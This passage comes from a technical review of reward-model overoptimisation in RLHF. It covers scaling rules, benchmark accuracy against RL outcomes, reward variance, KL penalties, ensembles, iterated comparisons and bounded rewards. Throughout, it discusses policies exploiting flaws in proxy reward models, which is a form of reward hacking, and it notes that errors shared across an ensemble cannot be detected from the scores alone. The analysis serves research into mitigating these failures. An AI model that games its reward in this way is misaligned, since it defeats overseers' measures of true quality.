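Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with best-of-*n*, for *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, which is too close to √log *M* to tell the two apart for that proxy. For the larger proxies, √log *M* fitted better when the labels contained no noise.

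The experiment is stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the proposed explanation. The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of all the others, but a shared encoder is useful because it generalises to new answers, and the researchers tested their proxies on new prompts. They also enlarged the data set by adding prompts, so the results combine the effects of more comparisons and more varied ones. Finally, the rule gives the best gain possible with a given amount of data, so it explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses.

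### How well accuracy predicts usefulness

Engineers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, but whether this works depends on how they will use the model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven other tests, including mathematics and programming. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and their results on these tests was 0.87.

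However, choosing among sixteen answers is only light optimisation. A flaw that occurs in one answer in 1,000 would appear for only 1.6% of prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about heavier optimisation.

For reinforcement learning, the relationship between benchmark score and results was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with PPO using 17 of the reward models. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different starting models, even if the reward model was among the best on the benchmark. The researchers therefore advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model.

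Other studies have also found weak relationships. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasoning and found correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy and results after reinforcement learning on three benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models for personal preferences. Rankings from two existing data sets had correlations of only 0.03 and 0.14 with results after PPO, and rankings from its own benchmark had a correlation of 0.37. These three values are all possible when ranking six models, so the sample was probably too small to show much.

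In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the gold standard. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried a modified accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the language model's average, since training wouldn't make such an answer more likely. The modified version usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

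### Same order, different spacing

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. In the simplified setting that Shang and colleagues analyse, training changes an answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) at this rate:

probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a language model gives three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, with equal probability. The reward models in the table all rank *c* first, *b* second and *a* third, so they agree on every pair.

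| Rewards for *a*, *b*, *c* | Change for *a* | Change for *b* | Change for *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 1 | −0.122 | −0.089 | +0.211 |
| 0, 0.9, 1 | −0.211 | +0.089 | +0.122 |
| 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | −0.003 | 0 | +0.003 |

The first model makes *b* less likely, the second makes it more likely, and the third barely changes anything. Best-of-*n* would pick *c* with all three models, which helps explain why accuracy predicts the results of best-of-*n* better.

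The Bradley–Terry loss constrains the order of two items more tightly than the gap between their scores. If the network scores a clear winner below the loser, the loss is at least 0.693. Once the winner leads by 4 points, the loss is 0.018, and doubling the lead to 8 points reduces it by less than 0.02. The loss is lowest at a specific gap only when the labels are noisy, and estimating a large gap requires many judgements because the weaker item rarely wins. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the network's design and on when training stops.

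Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning is slow when the answers a language model is likely to give receive similar rewards, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of these rewards to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance a thousandfold raises the lower limit on the time tenfold.

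They tested this with five reward models trained on different mixtures of comparisons. Some pairs contained the language model's own answers, and the rest came from a public data set. They also used the gold reward itself and a compressed version of it, which kept answers in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on the data set's answers |
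|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the data set's answers. The compressed gold reward led to slower improvement than the less accurate models, and during the first two passes a learned reward did better than the gold reward. With longer training, learned rewards levelled off sooner, and the gold score sometimes fell. The correlations come from only six rewards, the five learned ones and the compressed gold reward, and the only perfectly accurate one also had the lowest variance.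 They therefore don't show that accuracy is harmful, though they do show that it isn't enough.

Variance doesn't capture everything either. The first two reward models in the three-answer example have the same variance but push *b* in opposite directions. Shang and colleagues prove that if a mediocre answer starts out much more likely than the best one, accurate rewards can first draw the language model towards the mediocre answer, where it may stay for a long time. Underrating the mediocre answer avoids this delay, so an error that lowers accuracy can speed up learning.

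A small model trained to follow two instructions at once showed a similar effect. When it received half a point for each instruction, it sometimes learned only the easier one, but it could learn both when it was rewarded only for following both. The half points did no harm when the two instructions were about equally easy at the start.

### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

A common remedy is to reduce the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence, so that a larger change in the language model's behaviour needs a larger gain in score to offset it. This limits how far the language model can move into regions where the reward model extrapolates.

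In the 2022 study, however, the penalty had no more effect than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty raised the proxy score at that divergence, which widened the gap between predicted and true quality. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The KL divergence also measures every change in behaviour, whether or not it affects quality. Harmless changes of wording can bring a language model to its divergence limit, while a small change that adds little to the divergence can exploit the reward model.

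The rule from Aouad and colleagues suggests that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies raising the limit by about 2.3. For best-of-*n*, that means about ten times as many candidates.

### Ensembles

If several reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores reduces the errors that optimisation can exploit. In the best-of-*n* example, suppose only one of five models overrates the flawed answer. That model scores it 10 and the others score it −2, for an average of 0.4, which is too low to win against many ordinary answers. If all five models make the same mistake, the average is still 10.

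Afrin and Shihab express this with a standard formula. If *J* models have errors of variance *σ*² and average correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average error is:

*σ*²(1/*J* + *ρ*(*J* − 1)/*J*)

Without the rare flaw, choosing the best of 100 answers gave a true quality of 1.77. Using five models with independent errors would raise this to 2.29. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, five models would raise it only to 1.98, and adding more models could not raise it above 2.05.

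Disagreement between reward models can't reveal the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that these errors can't be detected from the scores alone, because a shared overestimate looks exactly like higher quality. Detecting them requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or a program that checks answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the trained policy approaches the best possible one, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the best policy for the biased reward.

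Experiments support this. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the gold-standard method of Gao and colleagues and found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation. In *Helping or Herding?*, ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate overoptimisation, because all their members made some of the same mistakes.

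### Fresh comparisons on the policy's own outputs

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. The new pairs contain the policy's current answers, including those that exploit the old reward model, so annotators can rank those answers lower.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. If *k* rounds each cover an equal share of the distance *d*, and *α* and *β* stay the same in every round, the final gain is:

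*d*(*α* − *β* log *d* + *β* log *k*)

A second round therefore adds 0.69*βd*, a third 0.41*βd* and a fourth 0.29*βd*. The *α* term doesn't change, so fresh comparisons don't remove the overestimates caused by random error.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold-standard reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, though it left less room for optimisation.

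The experiment by Razin and colleagues shows how a fixed test set can hide the benefit of training a reward model on comparisons between the language model's own answers. Raising the share of these comparisons from none to all increased accuracy on the language model's answers from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the variance of the reward. It also lowered accuracy on the data set's answers from 76.2% to 63.0%, so an engineer who tested only on the data set would have rejected the reward model that was most accurate on the language model's answers.

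### Bounded and centred rewards

Bounding a reward limits how much the policy can gain from a single overrated answer. In the best-of-*n* example, passing the scores through a sigmoid changes the flawed answer's score from 10 to almost 1 and a good answer's from 2.18 to 0.90. This shrinks the flawed answer's lead from 7.82 to 0.10, so reinforcement learning pushes the policy less strongly towards that answer. But the flawed answer still has the highest score, so best-of-*n* still chooses it.

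Bounding the reward also shrinks the differences between good answers. Scores of 4 and 6 become 0.982 and 0.998, so a language model that already gives good answers would learn slowly because its rewards vary little. A bound does not prevent over-optimisation either. Shang and colleagues keep all rewards between −1 and 1 in their analysis, and training can still favour a bad answer if its learned reward is higher than that of the best answer.

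Centring subtracts a constant from the scores, either the same one for every prompt or a different one for each. This does not change which answer best-of-*n* picks, or the difference between an answer's reward and the average for its prompt, which drives the learning in the three-answer example. Gao and colleagues centred their proxies after the experiments, setting the average score of the starting policy's answers to zero to make the scores comparable. They note that this does not affect best-of-*n*, and the over-optimisation in their results was the same with or without it.
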